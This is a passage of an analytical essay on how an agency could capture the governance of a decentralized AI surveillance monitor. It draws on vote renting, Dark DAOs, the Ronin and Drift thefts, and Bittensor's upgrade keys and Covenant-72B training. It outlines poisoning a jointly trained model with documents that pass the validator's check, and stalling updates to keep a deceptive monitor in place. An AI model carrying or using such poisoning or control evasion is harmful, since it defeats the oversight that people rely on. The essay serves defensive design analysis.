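### Markets that rent out votes

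Lending protocols require collateral because a borrower could otherwise keep the tokens. Paladin Lending avoids the need for collateral by never handing over the tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how owners deposit governance tokens in a pool. When a customer wants votes, Paladin moves tokens from the pool to a separate contract, which delegates their votes to the customer. The customer can vote but cannot sell or move the tokens. The tokens return to the pool when the customer's fee runs out, and the owners share the fees.

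Votes can be very cheap when buyers don't have to post collateral. LobbyFi, a newer market, sells the votes of tokens that their owners have delegated to it. In April 2025 a buyer paid 5 ether, roughly $10,000, for the votes of about 19 million ARB in an election to an oversight committee at Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. The tokens were worth around $6.5 million, so the votes cost about 0.15% as much as the tokens.

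At that rate, an agency could rent 20 million of the hypothetical DAO's tokens for about $31,000, if enough owners offered them. Under the attack-cost condition at Compound and BonkDAO, renting avoids most of the expense of buying tokens and the risk that their price will fall.

Renting votes through Paladin at least leaves a public record on the blockchain, so other members who are watching can see who is collecting votes and respond.

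### Why a small holder may sell cheaply

It might seem that owners would demand more than 0.15%, since a hostile vote could ruin their tokens. Buterin has explained why they may not, in an argument that Feichtinger and colleagues cite. An owner who cares only about money should sell a vote if

$$b > p \times L$$

where $b$ is the payment, $L$ is what the owner loses if the attack succeeds, and $p$ is the chance that this one vote decides the result.

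Suppose the invented DAO's 20 million delegated tokens belong to 20,000 people who hold 1,000 each and cast their own votes. An attack would halve the token's price, costing each holder $500. If one person's vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs that person 5 cents on average, so $1 is a generous offer. The attacker can buy the 10,001 votes needed for $10,001, and the 20,000 holders together lose $10 million.

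Each vote seller is right that refusing alone would change almost nothing, but the loss comes from everyone reasoning this way. Large holders are harder to bribe because their votes matter more and they lose more if the token price falls. However, a DAO that depends on a few large holders gives an attacker fewer people to persuade.

Some people would refuse on principle, and more would probably refuse if they knew the buyer wanted to hide illegal searches. But the buyer needn't say so, and a hidden fault in the model would not lower the token's price, so $L$ is close to zero. The people searched without a warrant bear the harm, and they may own no tokens.

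### Selling a vote in secret

A vote buyer who wants secrecy has to trust the seller, who could take the money and vote the other way. If the buyer demands the seller's private key, the secret number that controls an address, the buyer can cast the vote himself, but he can also steal the tokens.

A Dark DAO solves this problem with trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer chip that can prove which program it is running and hide the program's data, even from the computer's owner. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes how a program inside a TEE could hold the key for both parties, an arrangement called key encumbrance:

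1. The program creates a new key that no human ever sees, and the seller moves tokens to the address it controls. An ordinary key would not do, because the seller would have a copy and could vote without the program.
2. The TEE proves to the buyer that it is running the agreed program.
3. The buyer pays, and the program lets him use the key for the agreed votes and nothing else.
4. The seller can still use the key to manage the tokens, as long as this doesn't break the agreement.

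Neither side has to trust the other or use a middleman. Other members see only an ordinary address casting an ordinary vote. The main remaining risk for both sides is that a hardware flaw could expose the key.

The hardware is already in common use. Allen and colleagues report that operators now use trusted computing to construct nearly half of Ethereum's blocks. *DAO Decentralization* found that existing trusted execution environments (TEEs) were sufficient for a Dark DAO, and *Liquefaction* (2024) later tried key encumbrance on live blockchains. Its wallet program ran on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs contracts inside TEEs, and held the key to an Ethereum address. These prototypes show that the mechanism works, but not that enough holders would use it to swing a vote.

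Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active Dark DAO in 2024, and no account of the later takeovers at Compound, Token of Power, BonkDAO or Term attributes votes to one. That is weak evidence that nobody has used one, because a successful purchase of votes would be hard to distinguish from honest voting. Thieves may also have had little need for one. Nobody stopped the BonkDAO attacker from voting openly, so secrecy would have gained him little. An agency trying to capture the monitor would value secrecy much more, because it needs the DAO to keep trusting the result.

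### What private ballots and locked tokens would change

Secret ballots make it hard to sell votes in ordinary elections, because the seller can't prove to the buyer how he voted. Several electronic voting designs are meant to provide the same protection, which researchers call coercion resistance. If a DAO adopted one, a buyer could no longer check the public record to see whether the people he had paid voted as agreed.

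That would stop simple bribery but not a Dark DAO. *Liquefaction* points out that none of these designs accounts for key encumbrance, and that Dark DAOs effectively break them all. The designs generally rely on voters controlling their own keys and being able to deceive a buyer in private. With an encumbered key, the program casts the vote, so the seller cannot cheat.

Giving each verified person one vote would not solve the problem either. Researchers have already applied encumbrance to email accounts, social media accounts and government-issued identities, so a person could rent out a verified identity much like a token. One proposed defence requires voters to prove that they know their keys outright, without an intermediary program, but every voter would have to do this.

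Private voting can also hide who is behind a takeover. Steem users could see within hours that Binance and Huobi had voted, and the exchanges gave way to public anger the next day. With secret ballots, users would have known that 20 strangers had won but not who had elected them. A DAO could require exchanges and other custodians to vote publicly and let individuals vote privately, but it would first have to know which addresses belong to custodians.

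Locking tokens, as Curve does, deters only attackers who own the tokens they vote with. Steem's thirteen-week lock didn't deter the exchanges, because the tokens they locked belonged to their customers. A lock of several years would make an exchange more reluctant, because it has to be able to pay customers who want to withdraw. It would be less effective against a Dark DAO, because the lock ties tokens to an address, and an owner with an encumbered key can rent out the address's votes without moving the tokens.

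## Ronin, 2022: a federation of nine keys with four in one company

An attacker can buy, borrow or rent token votes because tokens change hands freely. Seats in a federation of named key holders are not traded this way. Suppose five of the nine institutions imagined earlier, which include a supreme court and a press association, must sign each new version of the surveillance monitor. An agency with $20 million cannot buy the court's seat on an exchange, and no custodian can vote in the court's place.

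Courts can also hold named members accountable. If a university signed a version built to hide illegal searches, victims could sue it and a judge could question its officers under oath. An anonymous token holder risks little beyond the value of their tokens. Nine institutions are also better able to check what they approve, because they can employ specialists, obtain security clearances for them and question the developers in person. Such a federation would have stopped every takeover described so far in which the attacker acquired tokens.

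The bridge of the Ronin blockchain worked this way in March 2022, when thieves took about $620 million from it.

### Four keys and a forgotten permission

Sky Mavis ran the Ronin blockchain for players of its online game, Axie Infinity. The bridge held the ether and USDC that players had deposited on Ethereum while they used matching tokens on Ronin. It released a deposit when five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that ran the chain, signed the withdrawal. Sky Mavis operated four of the nine.

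*Back to Building*, the post-mortem by Ronin's operator, traces the fifth signature to an earlier arrangement with the Axie DAO, which ran another validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist so that the company could sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. Attackers later tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted phishing message, got into the company's systems and reached its four validators. They then used the server for free transactions to obtain the DAO's signature.

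On 23 March, the attackers signed two false withdrawals totaling 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC. The U.S. Treasury valued the loss at almost $620 million, and *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (2025) at $624 million. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public notice, reported five hacked private keys, but it also explained that the DAO's signature came through the server. The attackers therefore didn't need the DAO's key to get its signature, and they probably never held it.

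Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, catalogued 72 attacks on bridges and checked whether the code had worked as intended in each. Ronin's code had, because the contract required five valid signatures and received them, so there was no flaw for a code audit to find. In 11 of the 72 attacks, the attackers gathered enough signers' keys to approve a release, and losses totaled $1.095 billion. Ronin accounts for more than half of that sum, so the total is a poor guide to the losses in a typical attack of this kind.

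Sky Mavis did not notice the theft for six days. It had no system for tracking large outflows and found out on 29 March because a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. No such user would expose a captured monitor, because people whose phone records an agency searches without a warrant usually don't know about the search and so cannot report a missing alert.

A limit on withdrawals would have saved most of the money. Ahmadvand and colleagues calculate that if a bridge starts with an allowance $C_0$ that refills at rate $r$, and its operators need time $\Delta$ to notice an attack and stop the bridge, then

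$$\text{loss} \leq C_0 + r\Delta$$

With an allowance of $1 million, a refill of $1 million a day and a stop after one hour, Ronin would have lost an estimated $1.04 million. One hour is optimistic, since the company took six days, but even over six days the loss would have been only $7 million. Both figures hold only if the attackers could not have lifted the limit themselves.

The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group on 14 April 2022. According to the U.S. Treasury, the North Korean state controls the group, which has ties to the country's main intelligence organization. Ronin is therefore the closest case so far to an intelligence agency attacking the monitor, although these attackers wanted money. The theft remained the largest in crypto until February 2025, when thieves took $1.5 billion in an attack the FBI also blamed on North Korea (Al-Monitor, 2025).

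The aftermath supports the argument that known members can be held accountable. Sky Mavis raised $150 million from investors and promised another $450 million of its own, and users got their ether and USDC back when the bridge reopened in June. About 56,000 ether from the Axie DAO's treasury was still missing, according to ForkLog. BONK holders had no company to turn to. But Sky Mavis could repay its users because their loss was financial, and repayment isn't possible for harms such as years of secret surveillance.

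### What nine keys are worth

Suppose that each of nine keys has a 0.1 chance of falling to an attacker, and that no key's fate affects another's. The chance that at least five fall is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} \, 0.1^k \, 0.9^{9-k} \approx 0.0009$$

or about one in 1,100. Now suppose that four of the keys sit in one company, which falls as a unit with probability 0.1. The attacker succeeds if the company falls along with at least one of the other five keys, or if the company holds but all five others fall:

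$$0.1 \times (1 - 0.9^5) + 0.9 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.041$$

This is one in 24, some 46 times higher, with the same nine keys and the same threshold.

The forgotten permission made capture more likely because it let whoever controlled Sky Mavis's systems get five signatures. The chance of capture was therefore about 0.1, the chance that the company alone would be compromised. On these assumptions, the other four validators added no protection.

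On 31 March 2022 Sky Mavis named the small number of validators as the root cause of the attack. That seems wrong, since nine independent keys would have been about a hundred times safer than the nine that Ronin had. The remedy made more sense, because adding validators reduces one company's share as long as others run the new ones. Sky Mavis replaced its own validators, raised the total to 11 and planned to have 21 within three months.

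Smaller clusters of keys also raise the risk. If four parties held two keys each and a fifth held one, the chance of capture would be 0.0086, almost ten times the figure for nine independent keys, even though no party would be close to holding a majority.

The starting figure of 0.1 is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. If each independent key has a 0.3 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least five are compromised rises to about 0.1. A state that can spend months on each institution might well have a 0.3 chance of success, particularly against a press association with a small computing staff. A federation of independent members is a good defence only if most of the members can also defend themselves.

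### Five to act, five to block

With nine keys and a threshold of five, any five members can block every action by refusing to sign, because only four signers remain. In general, in a federation with $n$ keys and a threshold of $k$, it takes $k$ members to act and $n-k+1$ to block. With nine keys, these two numbers always add up to ten, so raising the threshold to make capture harder also lets fewer members block an action.

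The table compares thresholds. Its last column is based on an assumed 0.1 chance that each member, independently of the others, will be unable or unwilling to sign when needed.

| Signatures needed | Members who can block | Capture, nine independent keys | Capture, four keys in one company | Too few members sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 120 |
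| 7 | 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 19 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 4 |

Sky Mavis had already faced this trade-off when it originally set the threshold at five of nine, which it said it did because some validators kept falling behind the chain and could not sign. After the theft, it raised the threshold to eight while the bridge was closed and a deadlock would have done little harm. At eight, two stalled validators are enough to stop all withdrawals. A company with four of the nine keys can also veto everything alone once the threshold reaches six, so the change reduced the risk that Sky Mavis's keys would be used to steal but increased the company's power to obstruct.

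Deadlock would benefit an agency that has learned to fool the monitor's current version. If eight of the nine signatures are required, the agency needs to influence only two members. They can cause deadlock without doing anything disgraceful, by asking for another round of tests each time.

Ahmadvand and colleagues advise bridge operators to separate the keys that stop the bridge from the keys that move assets, so that a few people can halt a theft without being able to commit one. This works for a bridge because a wrongful stop only delays users. But a small group that can halt updates to the monitor can also keep a bad version in place. With nine members, any three can block a new version if installing it takes seven signatures, or if it takes five and three can reject it.

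The federation could instead set a deadline after which absent members no longer count. That would prevent deadlock through neglect, but an attacker could then take members offline rather than steal their keys. Requiring five to seven signatures looks reasonable for nine members, and the choice depends on whether a dishonest update or a missing one would do more harm.

### Drift, 2026: valid signatures obtained by deception

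Thieves took nearly $300 million from Drift, an exchange on Solana, on 1 April 2026. In its first statement, quoted by Garcia (2026), Drift described a rapid takeover of its Security Council's administrative powers. The council was a multisig, like the emergency councils that some DAOs keep. Any two of its five members could change who administered the exchange, with no timelock. If each member independently had a 0.1 chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two would be compromised was 0.081, about 90 times the chance for at least five of nine.

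BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concluded from public data that the attackers had not stolen any signer's key. They apparently got two members to sign transactions without understanding their real effect. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it. The attackers used a durable nonce, a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely and is meant for people who sign on an offline device.

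By 23 March the attackers had the two signatures they needed. On 27 March Drift replaced a member of its council for unrelated reasons, which made those signatures useless. Three days later they had apparently obtained two more under the new membership. BlockSec suggests the change may even have helped the attackers, because members expect unusual signing requests during a handover.

On 1 April the attackers submitted the signed transactions and became administrators. They configured the exchange to accept a token they had created as collateral, set its price through a feed they controlled and raised the withdrawal limits. They then borrowed real assets against it in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes. A rate limit did not help because they could change it as administrators. BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, and Drift later listed $295.7 million.

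The attackers began preparing in autumn 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026), citing Drift's description of a months-long effort to win its contributors' trust. Drift (2026) later announced that the security firm Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group. BlockSec wrote two days after the theft, before Drift had published a full post-mortem, so exactly what the signers saw on their screens is less certain than the sequence of transactions on the blockchain.

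Drift complicates the calculation for Ronin. Two people with separate keys and judgement can still fall for the same story, especially if they read it through the same software. An attacker can also approach all the signers and needs to fool only the most trusting ones. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, describes a related failure at Binance in October 2026, when the exchange's own systems signed transactions that an attacker had written, and about $6.3 billion left the exchange.

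Drift's relaunch plan addresses several of these weaknesses. Signers will use devices reserved for signing, check each transaction outside the program requesting the signature, and avoid durable nonces. A timelock will delay administrative changes. The monitor's federation could adopt all of these measures, and it should also make each signature expire with its vote.

Drift will also share its signers' identities only with those who need to know them. This makes the signers harder to phish, but it conflicts with the case for federations because outsiders can't hold signers responsible without knowing who they are. The monitor's federation could publish the names of its institutions and keep secret which employees sign. A court or university would still answer for its signature, although an agency with good informants would probably learn the employees' names anyway.

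### What independence would require

A federation with nine listed members may have fewer than nine independent ones. At Multichain, another bridge in the catalogue of Ahmadvand and colleagues, one party controlled the whole signing system and could move the funds alone. Institutions that jointly held an AI would have to list everything they share and count how many keys could be reached through each item. At Ronin, five keys could be reached through Sky Mavis's staff, although the company officially held four.

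Shared suppliers are easy to overlook. Suppose the monitor's nine members share only a model of signing device, and attackers have a one in 100 chance of finding a flaw that lets them control it. The chance of capture rises from 0.0009 to about 0.011, twelve times as high. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) argues that machines in one cloud company's data centre do not truly distribute trust, because a malicious employee there could read the memory of all of them. The same holds if a single administrator runs machines for several members.

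Members can also share a source of information. In April 2026 attackers took $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge by corrupting the data feed of the single verifier that approved its messages. The monitor's members would decide on a new version largely from test reports. If one laboratory writes the reports for all nine, an agency that deceives the laboratory gets all nine to sign for a dishonest model in good faith.

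Staffing rules would have stopped the Ronin theft. Each member should employ its own signers and administrators, and no member should be able to sign for another, even temporarily during a heavy workload. Any unavoidable exception should expire automatically. Sky Mavis and the Axie DAO ended their arrangement on time, but the signing permission remained because removing it was a separate task.

Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because protecting the federation against legal orders would weaken its ability to check updates. The US government suspended two of Anthropic's models with one letter, and a government with all nine members on its territory could try to order five of them to sign. If no country is home to more than four members, no government can order a majority to sign. But a state is unlikely to show its police logs to foreign institutions, so foreign members could not examine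 the training data and would have to rely on the domestic members' judgement.

Shared funding may be the hardest tie between members to remove. A supreme court and two public universities can look like three independent members even though one finance ministry sets all their budgets. *The Design Space of Digital Payment Systems with Potential for CBDC* (2026) considers a digital currency operated jointly by the eurozone's national central banks, and notes that not all of them are entirely free from political influence. Central banks generally have stronger legal protection than universities or press associations. An endowment paid in advance would help, since a ministry can't threaten to withhold money that a member already has, but governments also influence who leads many public institutions.

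Outsiders can verify only part of this. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) examines how a single organization could build a system whose parts fail independently, and proposes letting users audit the system with secure hardware and a log that nobody can rewrite. Such an audit could show which program each member's server runs, but not who pays the member's staff or whether two directors owe their jobs to the same minister. Finding that out would require disclosure rules and someone with the power to investigate.

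Somebody also has to choose the members and replace them. If any five members can expel the other four, an attacker who briefly controls five can make that control permanent. After the theft, Ronin let a body of "governors" vote on new validators, upgrades and the bridge's daily limit. A year later, Sky Mavis announced that anyone with enough of Ronin's own token, RON, could become a validator, and that users would elect validators by delegating their tokens (Fortune, 2023). This reduced one company's control of the keys, but it also made validator seats depend on tokens that anyone can buy, as they had on Steem.

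## Bittensor, 2024-2026: an AI network whose upgrade keys stayed with a few

Ronin's operator eventually let token holders elect validators. Bittensor, the network that Grayscale promotes as an alternative to AI from large companies, has not gone that far. Its token, TAO, is traded worldwide, but as of October 2026 owning it gives no vote on changes to the network, and any two of three unnamed foundation employees can rewrite the network's rules. The organizations that built Bittensor kept this control rather than seizing it. Bittensor is also closer to the surveillance monitor than the other cases are, because it pays people to train and run AI.

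### How Bittensor pays for AI work

Bittensor consists of subnets, separate markets that each pay for one task, such as answering prompts, translating text or storing data. A subnet's owner writes its rules. Miners do the work, and validators send them tasks and score the results. The network creates new TAO with every block and distributes it among these groups. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, give the split as 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to subnet owners.

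TAO holders can stake their tokens, committing them to the network for a share of its income. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much new TAO each subnet received. An upgrade then tied these payments, called emissions, to staking. To back a subnet, a holder puts TAO into its pool and receives the subnet's own token, alpha. The more TAO a pool contains, the more new TAO the subnet tends to receive.

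Stake also decides whose scores count. For each miner, the network calculates the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and lowers any score above it to the median. Suppose one validator gives a miner 0.9, while two others give 0.1 and 0.2. If the first validator has 40% of the stake and the others have 25% and 35%, the weighted median is 0.2, and the network lowers the 0.9 to 0.2. If the first validator has 60%, the median is 0.9 and that score stands. In a subnet that ran the surveillance monitor, an agency with more than half of the stake would not need to change any code to pay operators for approving its searches.

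### Two signatures out of three

Blockworks' *Token Transparency*, a disclosure filing on the project as of 7 October 2026, describes who controls the software underneath the subnets. The Rao Foundation runs the nodes that produce blocks. Bittensor calls this proof of authority: only approved computers can add blocks, and an administrator can change the list. A group called the Triumvirate holds the "sudo" key, which gives full powers over the chain. The key is a multisig that needs two of three signatures, and only the Triumvirate can pause or upgrade the network. The Triumvirate's members work for a different organization, the Opentensor Foundation, which has not named them.

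*Governance*, part of Bittensor's own documentation, also states that "There is no on-chain voting today." Documentation that Bittensor had online in 2025 described a Senate of large stakeholders and claimed that an attacker would have to compromise a Triumvirate member and also control most of the Senate's seats. Developers have since removed the Senate's code, so large stakeholders formally have less say now than they had a year earlier. The Blockworks filing still lists Senate members among the project's leadership, although it states elsewhere that the software contains no Senate.

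If each key had an independent 0.1 chance of being compromised, as in the Ronin calculation, the chance of losing at least two of three would be 0.028. That is about 30 times the chance of losing at least five of nine independent keys. But the Opentensor Foundation employs all three holders, so anyone who gained control of it could probably get all the signatures. A government could also send its demands in a single letter to that foundation, or to the foundation that runs the nodes.

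Leaving upgrades to a few people at first is reasonable because new software needs frequent repairs, and three colleagues can make them faster than a large group of strangers. An emergency at Bittensor in 2024 showed both the value of this speed and who had the power to use it.

### The 2024 theft and the halt

On 22 May 2024, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download code. According to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) by Manifold, a company that works on the network, the attacker had added a function with the harmless-sounding name `validate` to one file. When a user unlocked a wallet, the function sent the private key to a web address that differed from the foundation's only in its ending.

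The attacker collected keys for weeks and used them on the evening of 2 July. The table combines Manifold's timeline with the foundation's, as given in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:06 | The attacker begins to empty wallets. |
| 19:20 | He starts moving TAO over a bridge to Ethereum. |
| 19:26 | The Opentensor Foundation notices unusual transfers. |
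| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team close the bridge. |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the validators behind a firewall, and transactions stop. |

He took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. Of this, 3,000 TAO crossed the bridge before it closed, and another 10,000 got stuck there because he kept sending. Manifold admits it was largely lucky to be in a position to act.

The foundation decided to stop the chain, and its developers did so 15 minutes after they noticed the theft. Neither timeline includes a vote of TAO holders, and 15 minutes would have left no time for one. The foundation apparently didn't need to change the chain's rules either. It controlled access to the machines and stopped the chain by cutting off their connections.

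This was a good response to a theft, and far faster than Sky Mavis's. But the halt also blocked every honest user's transactions, which had still not resumed about 35 hours later. The episode undercuts Grayscale's comparison of Bittensor with Bitcoin, because one foundation stopped all transactions at once. A government that wanted to silence the surveillance monitor could order the same kind of halt.

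The way the attacker got in is just as relevant, because operators of the monitor would also have to download new versions, and those who skipped the hash check could install a false one in the same way. The false package had the number of the foundation's next official release, 6.12.2. Manifold found that the release process had no automated checks and suggested that a slow upgrade on the same day may have hidden the error message.

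### How few hold the stake

Stake determines who gets paid, though not who controls upgrades, and very few wallets hold most of it. Lui and Sun, who work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, collected daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Their share was below 50% in only three subnets. In more than half of all 64, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority.

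These percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat. Most wallets belong to miners, who don't need to hold stake to do their work, so counting them makes stake look more concentrated. Among validators alone, the top 1% held about 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Many people may also have delegated TAO to a single validator. The figures therefore measure who controls the stake, and ownership could be broader, as it was with the exchanges' deposits on Steem.

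Another of Lui and Sun's measures is easier to interpret. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of all the shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the fraction of the stake in wallet $i$. If $n$ wallets hold equal amounts, the index is $1/n$. The median subnet scored 0.0886, the same as about 11 equal wallets would. For validators alone the median was 0.06, or about 17 equal wallets. A subnet with hundreds or thousands of participants thus had about as many effective decision makers as the nine-member federation imagined earlier, except that nobody had chosen them for their independence.

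Concentration was lower in subnets that were older or had more participants. Pay was also more closely correlated with stake than with quality. Among miners, the correlation between pay and stake was 0.5 to 0.8, while the correlation between pay and validators' trust in the miner was only 0.1 to 0.3. Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than good work. That may be right, but the correlations can't establish it, since successful miners might leave their earnings staked.

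The paper proposes capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In its data, this cap raised the number of wallets that would have to collude. But a large holder could get around it by spreading tokens over many wallets. The data also end the day before the February 2025 upgrade, so they describe how stake was distributed under the old payment rules.

### Covenant-72B: shared computing, central decisions

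One Bittensor subnet produced what may be the best evidence that strangers can train a large AI model together. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reported training a language model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with enough hardware could join without permission. Most of the researchers worked at Covenant AI, the company that ran the subnet.

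Large models normally need thousands of chips in one building, because the chips exchange results after every training step. Covenant's participants, called peers, exchanged results much less often. Each had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and a full copy of the model. A peer trained its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the data and then calculated how far the weights had moved. The peers averaged these changes and all started the next round from the same new weights:

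$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \frac{\alpha}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for the weights at round $t$, $R$ for the number of peers, $\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$ for the compressed change from peer $r$, and $\alpha$ for the step size.

Compression made this practical. From every block of 4,096 changes, a peer sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest for later rounds. Each of the 64 took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which reduced the block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a factor of about 146. Each round took 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication.

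Because anyone could join, the run also needed protection against lazy or malicious peers. A validator tested whether each peer's contribution reduced the model's errors on small samples of text. If the contribution helped more with random text than with the text assigned to that peer, the validator lowered the peer's score, on the assumption that it had copied another peer or skipped the work. The system also scaled contributions so that no single peer could dominate the average. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each round.

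These peers supplied computing power but did not decide what the model would learn. Lidin and colleagues chose the design, the training text (about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, mostly from the web) and the blend of higher-quality data for the final phase. They prepared the data and told peers which parts to use. When progress stalled late in the run, they changed the step size. They then trained the model to hold conversations, separately from the open network, and released the weights under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. They describe no vote on these decisions. Every peer's contribution also passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

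An agency that wanted to corrupt a monitor trained this way would therefore do best to influence the research team, as it would at an ordinary company. It might also be able to join as a peer, since participation was open. The validator checked whether a contribution made the model better at predicting text, and a peer who mixed a few poisoned documents into its assignment might pass that check.

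Releasing the weights transferred more power than open training did, because nobody can recall the copies and anyone dissatisfied with Covenant's decisions can train the model further. But the agencies would still choose which copy of the monitor receives their logs.

Lidin and colleagues call the model broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. The table gives percentage accuracy on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, before any training for conversation.

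| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

The claim is fair for these models, but Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, nearly three years before the Covenant report. Lidin and colleagues mention newer models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples of expensive central training but do not test against them. Their results support the view that open training can match what a large company achieved in 2023, with less training text, but are not evidence that it can match the leading models of 2026. An agency with a leading model could be trying to fool a monitor several generations behind it.

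The cost of decentralized training is also unsettled. Allen and colleagues observe that the industry has focused on showing that such training is feasible, and they call for direct cost comparisons with centralized training.

### "Decentralization theatre"

Covenant AI left Bittensor the month after it published the model. Its founder Sam Dare, who co-wrote the report, announced the departure on 9 April 2026 and called the network's central promise "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He blamed Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who had written a paper with Dare and others on the scoring method Covenant used.

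The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* lists four charges. Dare alleged that Steeves had

- suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets,
- taken away the team's power to moderate its community channels,
- deprecated its subnet infrastructure (withdrawn support for it) without agreement, and
- put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales during the conflict.

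Steeves responded to each charge the next day. On emissions, he wrote, "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions." He acknowledged selling some of his alpha in Covenant's three subnets. BTC-ECHO reported at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations.

The blockchain records the emissions each subnet received, so anyone can check whether and when Covenant's income fell. But a fall wouldn't prove that somebody had suspended the emissions. They depend partly on the TAO in a subnet's pool, and a large holder who sells alpha takes TAO out of it. Even if Steeves's denial is true, he could have reduced Covenant's income by selling alpha.

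His denial also fits the formal structure. Steeves had stepped down in February as head of the Opentensor Foundation, whose employees hold the keys that could change the emission rules. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* reports Dare's broader complaint that Steeves kept effective control of the Triumvirate and resisted handing over authority. Chain records can't be used to check this, because they show which keys signed an upgrade but not who asked for the signatures, and outsiders can't question keyholders whose names they don't know.

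Token sales are also public, but they don't reveal the seller's motive. The chat services that host community channels keep their moderation records outside the blockchain. The software's history might show who withdrew support from which infrastructure, but Dare's real objection was that nobody had consulted him.

Dare had a financial interest. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, an outlet devoted to the network, reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million. TAO Times' *Breaking of the Covenant*, which takes Steeves's side, adds that Covenant-72B's success had raised the total value of one subnet's tokens from $20 million to $100 million. Dare may have sold because he had lost faith in the network or because he wanted to cash in near the top, but neither motive would make his account of the Triumvirate true or false.

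BTC-ECHO and TAO Daily both reported that TAO fell by about 18%. The prices TAO Daily gave, from $337 to a low of $262, amount to a 22% fall, so the 18% figure was probably measured at a different moment. The Block first reported a 15% fall and a partial recovery to $294, while CryptoSlate reported a 27% fall and a $900 million loss in market value. TAO holders could not vote to investigate the charges or replace anyone, so most of them could only sell or wait.

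Steeves's circle later announced a plan to tie subnet ownership to locked tokens, BTC-ECHO reported. The plan would make it harder for a subnet owner to sell out and leave suddenly, but it would not restrict the Triumvirate, which Dare had complained about. Allen and colleagues write that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only". On the formal evidence, that description fits Bittensor's upgrade process, regardless of who was right about Covenant's income.

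### The promised handover

In June 2026 Steeves published a roadmap aiming for full decentralization by around December 2027, according to Blockworks. The same month, *Governance* (2026), on the network-tracking site Taostats, noted that the code for the new voting system was unfinished. The system was still not in use when the August version of Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) appeared, and the October filing describes the old arrangement.

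Under the plan, up to 20 appointed proposers may submit changes. The Triumvirate has seven days to consider each one, and two of its three members must approve it. The change then goes to at most 32 reviewers. Half of the seats go to the largest stakeholders and half to the owners of the most valuable subnets. The seats are refilled every 60 days.

A change takes effect after 24 hours unless the reviewers object, and objections can extend the wait to two days at most. With all 32 seats filled by different people, 17 would have to vote no within that time to stop a change. Term Labs also relied on objections, and its depositors ignored the votes. Bittensor's reviewers are fewer and have more at stake, so they would probably pay closer attention. But if 24 of them vote yes, the change takes effect in the next block, leaving everyone else no time to react. Until people occupy the seats, the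 review provides no check, as Bittensor warns.

The plan does defend against sudden purchases of stake. It ranks stakeholders by a moving average of their holdings, and a newcomer must wait about 30 days to be eligible. If each new sample counts for 2% of the average, as the plan's figures suggest, then after $n$ samples a purchase counts for a fraction

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

of its size. There are about seven samples a day, so an established holder's purchase would count for half after five days and for nearly 99% after 30. This resembles the weighted snapshots that Wango and colleagues proposed, over a more useful period. It would stop someone who borrows stake for a day, but an intelligence agency can wait a month.

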